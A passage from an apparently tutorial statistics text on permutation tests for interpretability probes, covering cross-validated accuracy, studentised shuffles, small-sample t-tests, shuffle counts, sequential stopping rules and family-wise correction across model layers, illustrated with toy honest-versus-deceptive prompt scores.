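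This difference averages less than zero for a player whose shots are independent, but the t-test assumed it would average zero. Three coin flips show why it is negative. For each sequence with at least one head in the first two flips, we can calculate the proportion of those heads that are followed by another head. The average of these proportions across the sequences is 5/12, not 1/2.

Shuffling each player's hits and misses reproduces the bias, so the real result can be compared fairly with the shuffled ones. A 2018 reanalysis did this and concluded that the hot hand was real. However, Ritzwoller and colleagues report that the finding came entirely from one player, whose p-value was 0.0008. Without that player, the sample was too small to settle the question, even though the shuffle had corrected the baseline.

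One of the best reasons to shuffle is that interpretability researchers often invent their own statistics, and the centre of an invented statistic's null distribution is rarely known in advance.

### Why cross-validated accuracy is not binomial

Cross-validated predictions are not independent, so a probe that gets 27 of 40 prompts right can't safely be tested by calculating how often 40 coin flips give at least 27 heads. In leave-one-out cross-validation, any two of the 40 probes share 38 of their 39 training prompts. If a quirk of the data misleads one probe, it probably misleads many others, so correct and incorrect predictions come in clumps. *Decoding intracranial EEG data with multiple kernel learning method* points out that even with ten folds, two folds share up to 80% of the data for training.

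Noirhomme, Lesenfants and colleagues (2014), in *Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies*, measured the effect. They generated random features and random labels for 30, 50 or 100 trials, 10,000 times for each setting, and trained a linear classifier. A test with a 5% cut-off should give a significant result in 5% of these data sets.

| Cross-validation | False positives, binomial test | False positives, label shuffle |
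|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 8–10% | 4% |
| 10 folds, repeated 10 times | 7% | 5% |
| 5 folds, repeated 10 times | 4–5% | 5% |
| 2 folds, repeated 10 times | 0–1% | 5% |

Repeating the cross-validation with new folds averages out some of the random variation, which narrows the true distribution. The binomial test does not account for this, so it becomes too strict. With five folds, the two errors happen to cancel.

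The binomial test's false positive rate also depends on the number of features. With 100 trials, leave-one-out cross-validation and a different linear classifier, it was 13% for 40 features and 2% for 10,000, while the shuffle's rate stayed between 4% and 5% throughout. Activations usually have thousands of dimensions, so a researcher can't tell in advance which way the binomial test will err.

The choice of test also changed conclusions about patients. Noirhomme and colleagues reanalysed brain recordings from 16 people with severe brain injuries, in which a classifier had been used to detect answers to questions. Three passed the binomial test, with accuracies of 50%, 50% and 57% against a chance level of 25%. Their shuffle p-values were 0.06, 0.08 and 0.03, so only one passed the shuffle test. The opposite error occurred in brain scans of 14 people with Parkinson's disease and 15 healthy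 people, where an accuracy of 62% was significant by shuffling but below the binomial threshold of 66%.

Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, have fewer reservations about the binomial test. They ran classifiers on 100 sets of pure noise, with sample sizes from 24 to 500, and saw two-class accuracies of 70% or more in the smaller samples. Their binomial thresholds at the 5% level are 70% for 20 samples, 62.5% for 40 and 58% for 100. An accuracy must exceed the threshold to be significant, because 14 correct out of 20, which is exactly 70%, has a p-value of 0.058. Thresholds from 10,000 shuffles were close to the binomial ones and slightly stricter in small samples.

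The two studies are compatible. Combrisson and Jerbi compared thresholds and didn't measure false positive rates, and a threshold that is slightly too low could easily produce the 7% false positive rate that Noirhomme and colleagues found with ten folds. Combrisson and Jerbi also accept that the binomial formula can be a poor choice below about 100 samples.

Counting repeats as extra trials is a much worse mistake. In a simulation in *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging*, a binomial test based on 15 blocks of brain data rejected none of 1,000 true null hypotheses. Testing each block ten times and counting every test as a new trial greatly overstated significance.

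The binomial test remains in use because it takes less computation than rerunning an analysis on shuffled labels. *Investigating singing imagery as an additional or alternative control task*, a study of brain-computer interfaces, used binomial thresholds for most of its comparisons and reran the full pipeline on shuffled labels only where there were few enough task combinations to make this practical. The binomial test is fine for a probe with a separate test set of independent items, except that its p-values can take only a few possible values when the test set is very small.

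### Unequal spread and the studentised shuffle

The main statistical objection to shuffling is that it tests a broader claim than many researchers intend. Labels are exchangeable only if both groups have the same distribution, including the same spread. Suppose honest and deceptive prompts have the same average score, but deceptive scores vary more. A rejection is correct because the labels carry information about the scores, but the researcher would be wrong to report that deceptive prompts score higher on average.

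Suppose group A has m units and variance σ²_A, and group B has n units and variance σ²_B. The true variance of the difference in averages is

σ²_A/m + σ²_B/n.

Shuffling mixes the groups, so both shuffled groups have roughly the same blended variance. If the two averages are equal, the variance of the shuffled difference works out in large samples as

σ²_A/n + σ²_B/m.

When labels are shuffled to test a difference in means, the variance of the null distribution is approximately the sum of each group's variance divided by the other group's size. Dividing by the other group's size makes no difference if the groups have the same size or the same variance. If the smaller group is more variable, the null distribution is too narrow and the test rejects too often. Chung and Romano warn that the researcher may then even conclude that the average is higher in the group where it is really lower.

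Their remedy is to studentise the statistic, which means dividing the difference by an estimate of its standard error that allows for unequal variances:

S = (average of A − average of B) / √(s²_A/m + s²_B/n),

where s²_A and s²_B are the sample variances. The researcher recomputes all of S, including the bottom line, after every shuffle. The same statistic is the basis of Welch's t-test, the version of the t-test that doesn't assume equal variances.

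Suppose five honest prompts score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and two deceptive prompts score 6 and 20. There are 21 ways to choose which two of the seven prompts get the deceptive label.

| Test, two-sided | p-value |
|---|---|
| Ordinary t-test | 0.050 |
| Shuffle of the difference in averages | 1/21 = 0.048 |
| Shuffle of the studentised difference | 3/21 = 0.143 |
| Welch's t-test | 0.39 |

The real labelling gives the largest difference in averages, but much of that difference comes from the single score of 20. Studentising takes this into account. Labelling 1 and 2 as deceptive, or 1 and 3, gives a smaller difference but a larger S, because the two scores in each pair are close together.

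The studentised shuffle has two guarantees. If the distributions are identical, it is as valid as any other permutation test, at any sample size. If only the averages are equal, its false positive rate approaches the cut-off as both groups grow, provided the variances are finite. Ritzwoller and colleagues checked the second guarantee on earnings data from about 50,000 Americans, adjusted so that men and women had the same average. In random samples of 100 people, the ordinary shuffle rejected too often, while the studentised one rejected at about the right rate.

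The second guarantee is of little use with only eight prompts. Chung and Romano's simulations compared the medians of two normal distributions with equal medians and unequal spreads, using a one-sided 5% cut-off. With five observations per group, the false positive rate was 10.8% without studentising and 8.0% with it. With 13 observations in one group and 21 in the other, it was 15.2% without studentising and 14.6% with it. The studentised rate fell to 6.2% only with 101 observations per group, when the rate without studentising was 23.1%.

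Studentising does not change the p-value when comparing averages in groups of equal size, because the studentised difference puts the labellings in the same order as the plain difference. The p-value for the eight prompts is therefore still 0.057. Starting with equal groups protects better than any later correction.

### How far the t-test's assumptions bend below ten units

Paul Bogdan, whose token experiment is described in the section on what may be shuffled, believes researchers worry too much about assumptions. He thinks independence and outliers matter, but violating most other assumptions has little practical effect. He also argues that unfamiliar methods make a paper harder to read. If the choice of test moves a p-value between 0.04 and 0.06, he considers the evidence weak whichever test is right, and thinks the researcher should collect more data. He still recommends permutation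 tests for checking complicated analyses.

Knief and Forstmeier (2021), in *Violating the normality assumption may be the lesser of two evils*, support this view. They simulated regressions with 100 combinations of distributions, many extremely skewed, and found p-values fairly reliable except when the data had influential outliers and the significance cut-off was very strict. Their simulations included no samples smaller than ten. They also warn that a randomisation test that ignores dependence can do more harm than a t-test on skewed data.

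For smaller samples, *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes* (de Winter, 2013) simulated each of the following situations 100,000 times, with no true difference and a two-sided 5% cut-off.

| Data | Group sizes | False positives, t-test | False positives, Welch's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-shaped, equal variances | 5 and 5 | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Bell-shaped, equal variances | 2 and 5 | 5.0% | 6.3% |
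| Strongly skewed | 3 and 3 | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Bell-shaped, one variance 16 times the other | 3 and 3 | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| The same, smaller group less variable | 2 and 5 | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| The same, smaller group more variable | 2 and 5 | 27.1% | 10.4% |

Bogdan's advice works well in the first three rows but fails badly in the last, where an ordinary shuffle would do no better. With 21 possible labellings, the shuffle rejects whenever the real labelling is the most extreme, which happens in nearly 30% of such experiments. Welch's test reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Adusah and Brooks (2011) found in *Type I Error Inflation of the Separate-Variances Welch t test* that with very small, unequal groups, the test rejects too often even when all its assumptions are true.

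The last row combines two problems that are fairly harmless separately. Höfler (2026) reports a criticism consistent with this, that claims of robustness rest on old simulations that violate one assumption at a time, while real data violate several at once.

Skew is also a bigger problem when there is only one group. When De Winter used a t-test to check whether the average of three strongly skewed values differed from zero, the false positive rate was 15.3%. With 15 values, it was still 13.9%. A researcher runs this kind of one-group test when checking whether the average difference across a few training runs is zero.

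Outliers can also hide a real effect. Suppose the highest deceptive score among the eight prompts is 80 instead of 8. The deceptive scores are now further from the honest ones on average, but the t-test's p-value rises from 0.027 to 0.29 because the outlier increases the estimated spread more than the difference in means. The shuffle's p-value stays at 0.057.

The t-test has a clear advantage when groups are tiny. With three units per group there are only 20 labellings, so a two-sided shuffle can't return a p-value below 2/20 = 0.10. In de Winter's simulations of groups this size, the t-test detected a difference of two standard deviations 46% of the time and a difference of four standard deviations 95% of the time. It can do this because it assumes a bell curve, which can't be checked with three values. Prompts are usually easy to add, so the best option is to follow Bogdan's advice and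 collect more data. Training runs are often harder to add, so someone comparing three runs with three others may have to rely on the assumption and should say so.

### Getting an interval from a shuffle

A p-value doesn't say how large a difference is. A researcher can get a confidence interval by inverting the test, which means testing every possible size of difference and keeping those the test doesn't reject:

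1. Choose a candidate difference δ and subtract it from every deceptive score. If the true difference is δ, the two groups should now be exchangeable.
2. Run the permutation test on the adjusted scores.
3. Keep δ if the p-value is above the cut-off.
4. Repeat for other values of δ.

With the eight prompts and a 5% cut-off, the test rejects only if the adjusted groups don't overlap. Subtracting more than 7 from the deceptive scores puts them all below the honest ones, and adding more than 1 puts them all above. The confidence interval therefore runs from −1 to 7. Its level is 68/70, or 97.1%, rather than exactly 95%, because the level must be a multiple of 1/70. The next narrower interval, from 1 to 6, has a level of 66/70, or 94.3%. The t-test's 95% interval, from 0.5 to 6.5, lies between the two.

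This method assumes that deception raises every score by the same amount. If the groups may also differ in spread, the researcher can invert the studentised test instead. *Permutation Tests at Nonparametric Rates* (2021) uses inversion to build confidence sets robust to such differences.

The bootstrap is a more common way to get an interval, but it is unreliable with very few units. Suppose a researcher has results from five training runs, draws five of them at random with replacement, takes the average, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages forms the interval. Every average lies within the range of the five original results, so the interval does too. If the results come from a symmetric distribution, all five fall on the same side of the true average in 1 experiment out of 16, and the interval misses it. The interval can't contain the true average more than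 93.75% of the time, however many times the researcher resamples. With three runs, the limit is 75%.

Actual coverage is lower than these limits. Resampled averages vary only √((n − 1)/n) times as much as they should, or 0.89 times for five runs. The bootstrap also ignores the uncertainty in estimating the spread from five values. For bell-shaped data, a 95% bootstrap interval from five runs contains the true average only about 85% of the time. For the eight prompts, resampling within each group gives an interval of roughly 1.5 to 5.5, about a third narrower than the t-test's.

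Chung and Romano prefer permutation tests because the bootstrap has no guarantee in finite samples. They do use the bootstrap to estimate the standard error in their studentised test for medians. This is safe when the distributions are identical, because the p-value still comes from the shuffle.

### Which method to use

All of these choices assume independent units, or a shuffle that respects their dependence.

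| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| Testing whether labels carry any information about scores | Ordinary shuffle |
| Comparing averages, equal group sizes | Ordinary shuffle; a t-test if there are no outliers or large differences in spread |
| Comparing averages, unequal group sizes | Studentised shuffle, treated as approximate in small samples |
| Three units per group | More units if possible; otherwise a t-test, with its assumptions stated |
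| Table of counts with expected counts below 5 | Shuffle |
| New statistic with no known null distribution | Shuffle |
| Cross-validated accuracy | Label shuffle, refitting the probe each time |
| Accuracy on a separate test set | Binomial test, or a shuffle of the test labels if the set is very small |
| Interval for a difference | Inverted shuffle or t-test; bootstrap only with dozens of units |

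## How many shuffles to run

Two numbers limit a permutation test: the number of distinct ways to rearrange the labels, which depends on the sample, and the number of rearrangements the researcher tries, which depends on the computing time available. More computing time can't make up for a small sample. Eight prompts split evenly between two labels have only 70 distinct labellings, so a million shuffles would keep drawing the same 70.

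### The smallest p-value a sample allows

The real labelling is always one of the possible labellings, so the p-value can't be lower than 1 divided by the number of possible labellings. This limit is the test's resolution floor. For two groups of n units each, there are (2n)! / (n! × n!) possible labellings.

| Units per group | Distinct labellings | One-sided floor | Two-sided floor |
|---|---|---|---|
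| 3 | 20 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0040 | 0.0079 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.0011 | 0.0022 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.0000054 | 0.000011 |

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains that the smallest possible p-value is twice as high for a two-sided test as for a one-sided test, because every labelling of two equal-sized groups has a mirror image. Swapping the two labels everywhere reverses the sign of the difference but keeps its size. The two-sided minimum also applies to the accuracy of a refitted probe, since a probe trained on swapped labels makes swapped predictions and gets the same number right.

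Unequal groups allow fewer labellings than equal ones, which raises the smallest possible p-value. Eight prompts can be labelled in 56 ways if three are deceptive, 28 if two are, and only 8 if one is. Ties raise the minimum further, as they did for the video codebook that gave nearly every video the same code. Restricted shuffles also allow fewer arrangements, as do paired differences, which the section on signs covers.

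Collecting more data from each unit doesn't lower the smallest p-value the test can reach. In biomedical imaging, thousands of images may come from a few dozen patients or bacterial samples. In *Beyond Perfect Scores*, Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026) shuffle labels among these independent sources, so the smallest possible p-value depends on the number of sources, not the number of images.

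Researchers should go through every labelling if they have the computing time, because the p-value then has no random error and anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same answer. Stoepker and Castro (2024), in *Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values*, did this for an experiment that compared the dried weights of ten treated and ten untreated plants, and got a p-value of 0.02417. Adding up fixed scores for all 184,756 labellings takes very little time. But if each labelling requires refitting a probe, and each refit takes one second, six against six takes about 15 minutes and ten against ten takes more than two days, so random draws become the practical choice.

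### Adding one to the count

Suppose a researcher draws B random shuffles, and b of them are hits, meaning that the shuffled statistic is at least as extreme as the real one. The obvious p-value is b/B, but the correct one is

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1).

The formula comes from ranking the real statistic among the shuffled ones:

1. Put the real statistic in a list with the B shuffled statistics, which makes B + 1 numbers.
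2. Under the null hypothesis, the real labelling is just another random draw. If there are no ties, the real statistic is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to B + 1.
3. With b hits, the real statistic has rank b + 1 from the top. The probability of a rank at least that high is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

The simpler b/B is an unbiased estimate of the p-value, but Phipson and Smyth show that using it as the p-value produces too many false positives. Even when the null hypothesis is true, the real statistic exceeds all B shuffled ones with probability 1/(B + 1), and b/B is then zero, which falls below any cut-off. For a cut-off of α, the false positive rate is (⌊αB⌋ + 1)/(B + 1).

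| Draws | False positives with b/B, cut-off 0.05 | False positives with b/B, cut-off 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 0.20% |
| 10,000 | 5.01% | 0.11% |

The error hardly matters for a single test with 1,000 shuffles and a cut-off of 0.05, but it matters a lot when someone runs many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will have a p-value of exactly zero, and these will stay significant after any correction for multiple testing. The same would happen with 30,000 features of a sparse autoencoder.

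The add-one formula sets a second lower limit on the p-value, 1/(B + 1), where B is the number of shuffles. The two EEG probes in Zare's study both beat all 100 shuffles, so both have a p-value of 1/101. But if the shuffled scores centred on 0.5, the Alzheimer's probe was about 5 standard deviations above them and the seizure probe about 29, and 100 shuffles are too few for the p-values to show this difference. If no shuffle scores as well as the real labels, the p-value from all possible labellings is probably below 3/B. Andrade's best model beat all 200 shuffles, which suggests that this p-value is below 0.015.

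### Repeated draws and the group condition

The add-one formula is exact when every draw is a different labelling, none of them is the original, and there are no ties. Most software draws each labelling independently, so labellings can repeat and the original can be drawn. The formula then gives a p-value that is slightly too large.

Phipson and Smyth give an exact formula for the p-value from B random draws. Under the null hypothesis, the p-value from all M labellings is equally likely to be 1/M, 2/M and so on up to 1. The exact p-value is the average, over these M values, of the binomial probability of b or fewer hits in B draws. For a one-sided test of five units against five with 100 draws, it is 0.0080 with no hits and 0.0475 with four, while the add-one formula gives 0.0099 and 0.0495.

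The exact formula can mislead when there are more draws than labellings. Suppose the eight prompts had separated perfectly, so the full one-sided p-value was 1/70, or 0.014. The original labelling would come up about 14 times in 1,000 draws. If it came up only ten times by chance, the add-one formula would give 0.011 and the exact formula about 0.002, both below the resolution floor of 1/70.

Drawing without repeats avoids this problem and, according to Phipson and Smyth, gives more power for the same number of draws. They consider it surprisingly hard to program, and Stoepker and Castro think it is rarely worth the effort. In a small experiment this is easy to program, because the computer can list all the labellings except the original and pick from the list.

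Programming errors can also produce impossible p-values. A program that counts only shuffled statistics *larger* than the real one will miss every repeat of the original labelling, and could report 1/1,001 for eight prompts. Rounding can have the same effect, because adding the same numbers in a different order may give a slightly different total. A program can avoid both errors by counting every shuffled statistic that is larger than the real one or within a tiny tolerance of it. A p-value far below the floor for the stated number of units suggests one of these errors or a shuffle at the wrong level.

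Random draws must also come from a set of shuffles that forms a group, as defined in the first section. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, point out that Phipson and Smyth's proof leaves out this condition. Step 2 above treats the real labelling as another draw. This is valid only if the shuffles that lead from any arrangement in the list to the others are the same kind of random draw as those that start from the real labelling. A group guarantees this.

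Balanced shuffles don't meet this condition, and adding one to the numerator and denominator doesn't correct the p-value. No balanced shuffle of the eight prompts reaches the observed total, so 1,000 draws would give a p-value of 1/1,001, or about 0.001, instead of the correct 0.029.

### Validity and simulation error

A permutation test is valid for any number of shuffles. With only 19, the p-value can reach 0.05 only if no shuffle gives a result at least as extreme as the observed one, which happens 1 time in 20 when the null hypothesis is true. Using few shuffles reduces power and makes the result harder to reproduce, but doesn't raise the false positive rate.

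People often use B = 99 or 999 draws because B + 1 is then a round number. A test with 99 draws and a cut-off of 0.05 has a false positive rate of exactly 5% if there are no ties, while 100 draws give 4.95%.

Running more shuffles makes the estimated p-value more precise. Each shuffle has probability p of giving a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one, where p is the p-value from all possible labellings. With B shuffles, the simulation error (the standard deviation of the estimated p-value over repeated runs) is therefore about √(p(1 − p)/B).

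| Draws | Simulation error near p = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 0.0007 |

Andrade's weakest result has a p-value of 0.0498 from 200 shuffles. The simulation error is about 0.015, so a new set of shuffles could easily have given a p-value above 0.05.

Resampling risk is the probability that the p-value from a random sample of shuffles falls on the opposite side of the cut-off from the full p-value. Stoepker and Castro calculate that if the full p-value is 0.06, 1,000 random shuffles will give a p-value below 0.05 about 7.8% of the time. The test is still valid, because validity is an average over all the data sets that could have occurred. The 7.8% is the risk for a researcher whose one data set has a full p-value of 0.06.

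Gandy's *Sequential Implementation of Monte Carlo Tests with Uniformly Bounded Resampling Risk* gives a similar example, in which a p-value estimated from 999 draws has a 14.6% risk of falling below the 0.10 cut-off when the full p-value is 0.11. No fixed number of draws can bring the worst-case risk below 50%, because the full p-value might be almost exactly at the cut-off. *A simple method for implementing Monte Carlo tests* (2016) makes this the main argument for letting the number of draws depend on the results.

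For small p-values, the error relative to the p-value is more useful. It is roughly 1/√b, so 100 hits give a p-value accurate to about 10%. These numbers are reasonable starting points when there are too many labellings to list:

| Purpose | Draws |
|---|---|
| Checking that the code works | 99 |
| Comparing with a cut-off of 0.05 when p is clearly above or below it | 999 |
| Reporting a p-value between about 0.03 and 0.07 | 9,999 or more |
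| Reporting a p-value near 0.001 to within about 10% | 99,999 |
| Meeting a stricter cut-off because of multiple tests | Enough to put 1/(B + 1) well below it |
| Any test where each shuffle takes minutes | A sequential method, described below |

The researcher should choose the number of shuffles before starting, and report it along with the number of hits and the number of distinct labellings. Stoepker and Castro warn against rerunning a test because the first result looked wrong. Someone who tries several random seeds and keeps the lowest p-value no longer has a valid test.

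### Why stopping at a good p-value is invalid

Stopping as soon as the p-value looks good produces too many false positives, though it can save a lot of computation when each shuffle means retraining a probe or a whole network. Suppose a researcher recalculates (b + 1)/(B + 1) after every shuffle and stops when it reaches 0.05. This can first happen at shuffle 19, if there have been no hits, and 5% of true null hypotheses will be rejected at that point. The next chances are at shuffle 39 with only one hit, shuffle 59 with only two, and so on. By shuffle 999, the researcher will have rejected about 8% of true null hypotheses. With b/B, half would be rejected after the first shuffle, because a single shuffle that isn't a hit gives a p-value of zero.

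Stoepker and Castro consider a researcher who planned 1,000 draws and has no hits after 30. Stopping then may not be safe, because if the full p-value were exactly 0.05, 30 draws would contain no hits 21% of the time.

Stopping because the p-value looks *bad* is much safer, since it only gives up a chance to reject. In 1991, Julian Besag and Peter Clifford turned this into a method:

1. Choose a number of hits, h, and a maximum number of draws.
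2. Draw shuffles one at a time and count the hits.
3. If the count reaches h before the maximum, stop. If this happens at draw ℓ, the p-value is h/ℓ.
4. Otherwise, continue to the maximum and use the add-one formula.

For example, if h is 10 and the tenth hit comes at draw 37, the p-value is 10/37 = 0.27. Step 3 doesn't need to add one. The tenth hit comes at draw 37 or later only if the first 36 draws contain at most nine hits, and the add-one formula gives that a probability of (9 + 1)/(36 + 1), which is also 10/37.

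With a maximum of 999 draws and a cut-off of 0.05, stopping after h = 50 hits never changes the decision, because the final p-value would be at least 51/1,000. If the full p-value is 0.5, the test stops after about 100 draws instead of 999. The method saves no draws when the effect is real, because it never stops early to reject.

### Methods that can stop in either direction

Gandy's 2009 method can stop early for either decision. It sets an upper and a lower boundary for the number of hits after each draw. The researcher stops without rejecting if the count crosses the upper boundary, and rejects if it crosses the lower one. Gandy calculates the boundaries so that if the full p-value were exactly at the cut-off, the count would have only a small probability ε, such as 0.001, of ever crossing each one. The decision then matches the full test's with probability at least 1 − ε.

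In one of Gandy's examples, a test on a table of 39 observations gave a p-value of 0.041 with 1,000 simulated tables. The sequential method hadn't reached a decision after 1,000 simulations, when its final estimate could still be anywhere between 0.027 and 0.080. It stopped after 8,574 simulations with an estimate of 0.040. The result was therefore very probably significant, but 1,000 simulations weren't enough to establish that.

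The overall false positive rate of Gandy's method can exceed the cut-off by up to ε, and the method will probably run forever if the full p-value equals the cut-off. Such a tie can easily happen in a small experiment. With three units per group, there are only 20 possible labellings, so a perfect one-sided result has a p-value of exactly 1/20. With a cut-off of 0.05, Gandy's method would probably never stop, whereas checking all 20 labellings would give the exact p-value.

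Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting*, treat the test as a game. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets before each draw on whether it will be a hit. Under the null hypothesis, after L hits in the first t − 1 draws, draw t is a hit with probability (L + 1)/(t + 1). The payouts must be fair at these odds, so if the null hypothesis is true, the gambler's expected wealth stays the same and the probability of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. A researcher with a cut-off of 0.05 can therefore reject the null hypothesis as soon as the gambler has 20 dollars, and can stop or continue at any time for any reason.

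The boldest gambler bets everything on "no hit" each time. The first win doubles the money, the second multiplies it by 3/2, the third by 4/3, and after 19 wins it reaches 20 dollars. But a single hit loses everything. Fischer and Ramdas recommend more cautious strategies that can survive some hits. One of them has a setting c, slightly below the cut-off, and is certain to reject eventually if the full p-value is below c. With c = 0.04, it rejects after 39 draws if there are no hits, or within 200 draws if there are at most five. With c = 0.049, it needs 77 draws without a hit. They also suggest giving up when the gambler's wealth falls below 5 cents.

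On data from a medical trial with 53 patients and an exact p-value of 0.026, this strategy rejected the null hypothesis in all 1,000 runs, after an average of 147 draws. The Besag–Clifford method, capped at 200 draws, almost always used all 200 and failed to reject in three runs.

Stoepker and Castro's method lets a researcher stop and report a p-value at any point. After each draw, it calculates a cautious upper limit for the p-value that all possible shuffles would give. It reports the lowest limit so far plus a small ε, so the reported p-value never rises as the draws continue. The probability that the method overstates the result's significance is at most ε, which Stoepker and Castro suggest setting to 0.00001. This guarantee requires more draws: even if no shuffled result is as extreme as the real one, it takes 339 to get below 0.05.

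They compared the methods on the plant experiment, where the full p-value is 0.024:

| Method | Average draws | Runs that failed to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Fischer and Ramdas | 167 | 1.7% |
| Gandy | 885 | None seen |
| Stoepker and Castro | 1,821 | None seen |

Stoepker and Castro advise against choosing a method by speed, because each offers a different guarantee. The betting method in this table and Gandy's method are for deciding whether p is below the cut-off, but their estimates of p can be far off. A researcher who wants to publish a p-value should use Stoepker and Castro's method or a fixed number of draws.

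### Fitting a curve to the tail

A p-value of 0.00001 normally takes at least 100,000 draws. In 2009, Theo Knijnenburg and colleagues proposed estimating such values from far fewer draws by fitting a smooth curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the largest shuffled statistics. *Faster permutation inference in brain imaging* gives the details:

1. Run a moderate number of shuffles and choose a threshold u that only the largest statistics exceed.
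2. Subtract u from each of these, and calculate the mean ȳ and variance s² of the excesses.
3. Calculate the scale, σ = ȳ(ȳ²/s² + 1)/2, and the shape, ξ = (ȳ²/s² − 1)/2.
4. Check the fit with a goodness-of-fit test.
5. If the real statistic exceeds u by y, multiply the proportion of shuffles above u by (1 − ξy/σ)^(1/ξ).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 shuffled statistics exceed 2, by an average of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The shape is then zero, and the formula in step 5 becomes e^(−y/σ) with σ = 0.4. If the real statistic is 5.2, the p-value is 0.1 × e^(−8), or about 0.00003. The add-one formula would give 1/1,001.

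The extra precision comes from the curve, because no shuffle came close to 5.2. If the standard deviation of the excesses were 0.44 instead of 0.40, the estimated p-value would be more than four times as high. Geneticists use the method anyway. *eQTLMAPT*, a program for studying how genetic variants affect gene activity, produced p-values as low as 10^−8 from 1,000 shuffles, which its developers describe as more precise. *NLCD*, a method for finding causal relations among genes, applies a version of the same fit, taken from the tool *EPEPT*, to 1,000 shuffles.

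With few units, the curve can give p-values smaller than the sample can support. Suppose the eight prompts had separated perfectly, with a deceptive total of 26. Twelve of the 70 labellings have totals of 22 or more. Fitting the curve to those twelve totals, with a threshold of 21.5, gives a p-value of 0.007, half the correct value of 1/70. The null distribution of a small experiment is a short list of values that ends at the most extreme labelling, so there is no smooth tail to extrapolate. Fitting a curve makes sense only when there are far more labellings than anyone could draw, and even then the result is an approximation without the permutation test's guarantee.

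### Cheaper shuffles for large data sets

*Cheap Permutation Testing* (2025) reduces the computation per shuffle instead of the number of shuffles. It divides the data into bins and shuffles whole bins. The method applies to statistics that average over pairs or small sets of data points, including the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which CKA rescales to compare two networks. It adds up the pairs within and between bins once, then reuses those sums for every shuffle. With 10,000 items in 100 bins, each shuffle rearranges a table of 100 by 100 sums instead of 10,000 by 10,000 pairs. The test keeps exact control of false positives and nearly the same power, and all the shuffles together take about as long as calculating the statistic once.

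Grouping examples into bins before shuffling is useful for comparing networks on thousands of independent images, but not for experiments with few units. Putting 20 prompts into four bins, two for each label, would leave only six ways to assign the labels, so the one-sided p-value could not be lower than 1/6.

Stoepker and Castro also mention an approach by Nick Koning and Jesse Hemerik, which replaces the full set of shuffles with a group small enough for a computer to go through completely. This removes the simulation error, but the smallest p-value the test can give then depends on the size of that group.

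## Testing many layers or features at once

Most researchers test more than one layer. Suppose a model has twelve layers, none of which carries any information about the labels. If the layers are independent, twelve tests with a 5% false positive rate each will produce at least one false positive 46% of the time. The probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests is called the family-wise error rate. The simplest way to keep it at 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of tests, so each layer needs a p-value of 0.05/12 = 0.0042 or lower.

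With four honest and four deceptive prompts, the lowest possible one-sided p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. Even a layer that separates the prompts perfectly would fail, and the researcher can know this before running the model. With five prompts in each group, the lowest p-value is 1/252, or 0.0040, and a layer that separates them perfectly narrowly passes.

### Comparing the best layer with the best shuffled layer

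Peter Westfall and Stanley Young described a better correction in a 1993 book. It is common in brain imaging, where a scan has thousands of locations to test and where uncorrected tests once found "activity" in a dead salmon. *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002), a primer for that field, traces the permutation approach there to a 1996 paper by Holmes and colleagues. For layers, the steps are:

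1. Calculate the same test statistic at every layer with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels once, and give every layer the same shuffled labels.
3. Recalculate the statistic at every layer, refitting any probes, and record only the largest value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times to get a null distribution of maxima.
5. The corrected p-value for a layer is the proportion of maxima at least as large as that layer's real statistic, counting the real run as one of the shuffles.

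The method works because a set of tests contains a false positive only if the largest statistic among the true null hypotheses passes the cut-off. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a brain-imaging paper, uses this argument and shuffles complete images to preserve the relationships between locations. In a network, using the same shuffle for all layers preserves the relationships between layers.

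Suppose earlier work supplies a direction for each of the twelve layers. The researcher ranks the eight prompts from 1 to 8 along each direction and adds up the ranks of the deceptive prompts. At the best layer, the deceptive prompts have the top four ranks, for a total of 26. A shuffle reaches 26 at a given layer only if it labels that layer's top four prompts as deceptive. The corrected p-value is therefore the number of different top-four sets among the twelve layers, divided by 70.

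| Different top-four sets among the twelve layers | Corrected p-value for a perfect layer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/70 = 0.014 |
| 3 | 3/70 = 0.043 |
| 4 | 4/70 = 0.057 |
| 12 | 12/70 = 0.171 |

Bonferroni multiplies 1/70 by twelve and gives 0.171 in every row. Neighbouring layers often rank prompts similarly, because each layer adds to what the previous one passed on, so the twelve tests may amount to only a few separate chances of a lucky result. Shuffling separately at each layer would lose this advantage, because the p-value would be 1 − (69/70)^12 = 0.159 however similar the layers were.

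Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011), in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*, describe correlated tests as equivalent to fewer "effective" tests. If the tests form B independent blocks and are perfectly correlated within each block, the cut-off for a single test is 1 − (1 − 0.05)^(1/B). A p-value of 1/70 (about 0.014) passes the cut-off for three blocks (0.017) but not for four (0.013). They also prove that for a large number of tests with few real effects and fairly small blocks, no other single cut-off has appreciably more power. But when p-values are discrete, the proof requires the sample to grow with the number of tests, so it gives little assurance for an experiment with eight prompts.

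### Putting layers on a common scale

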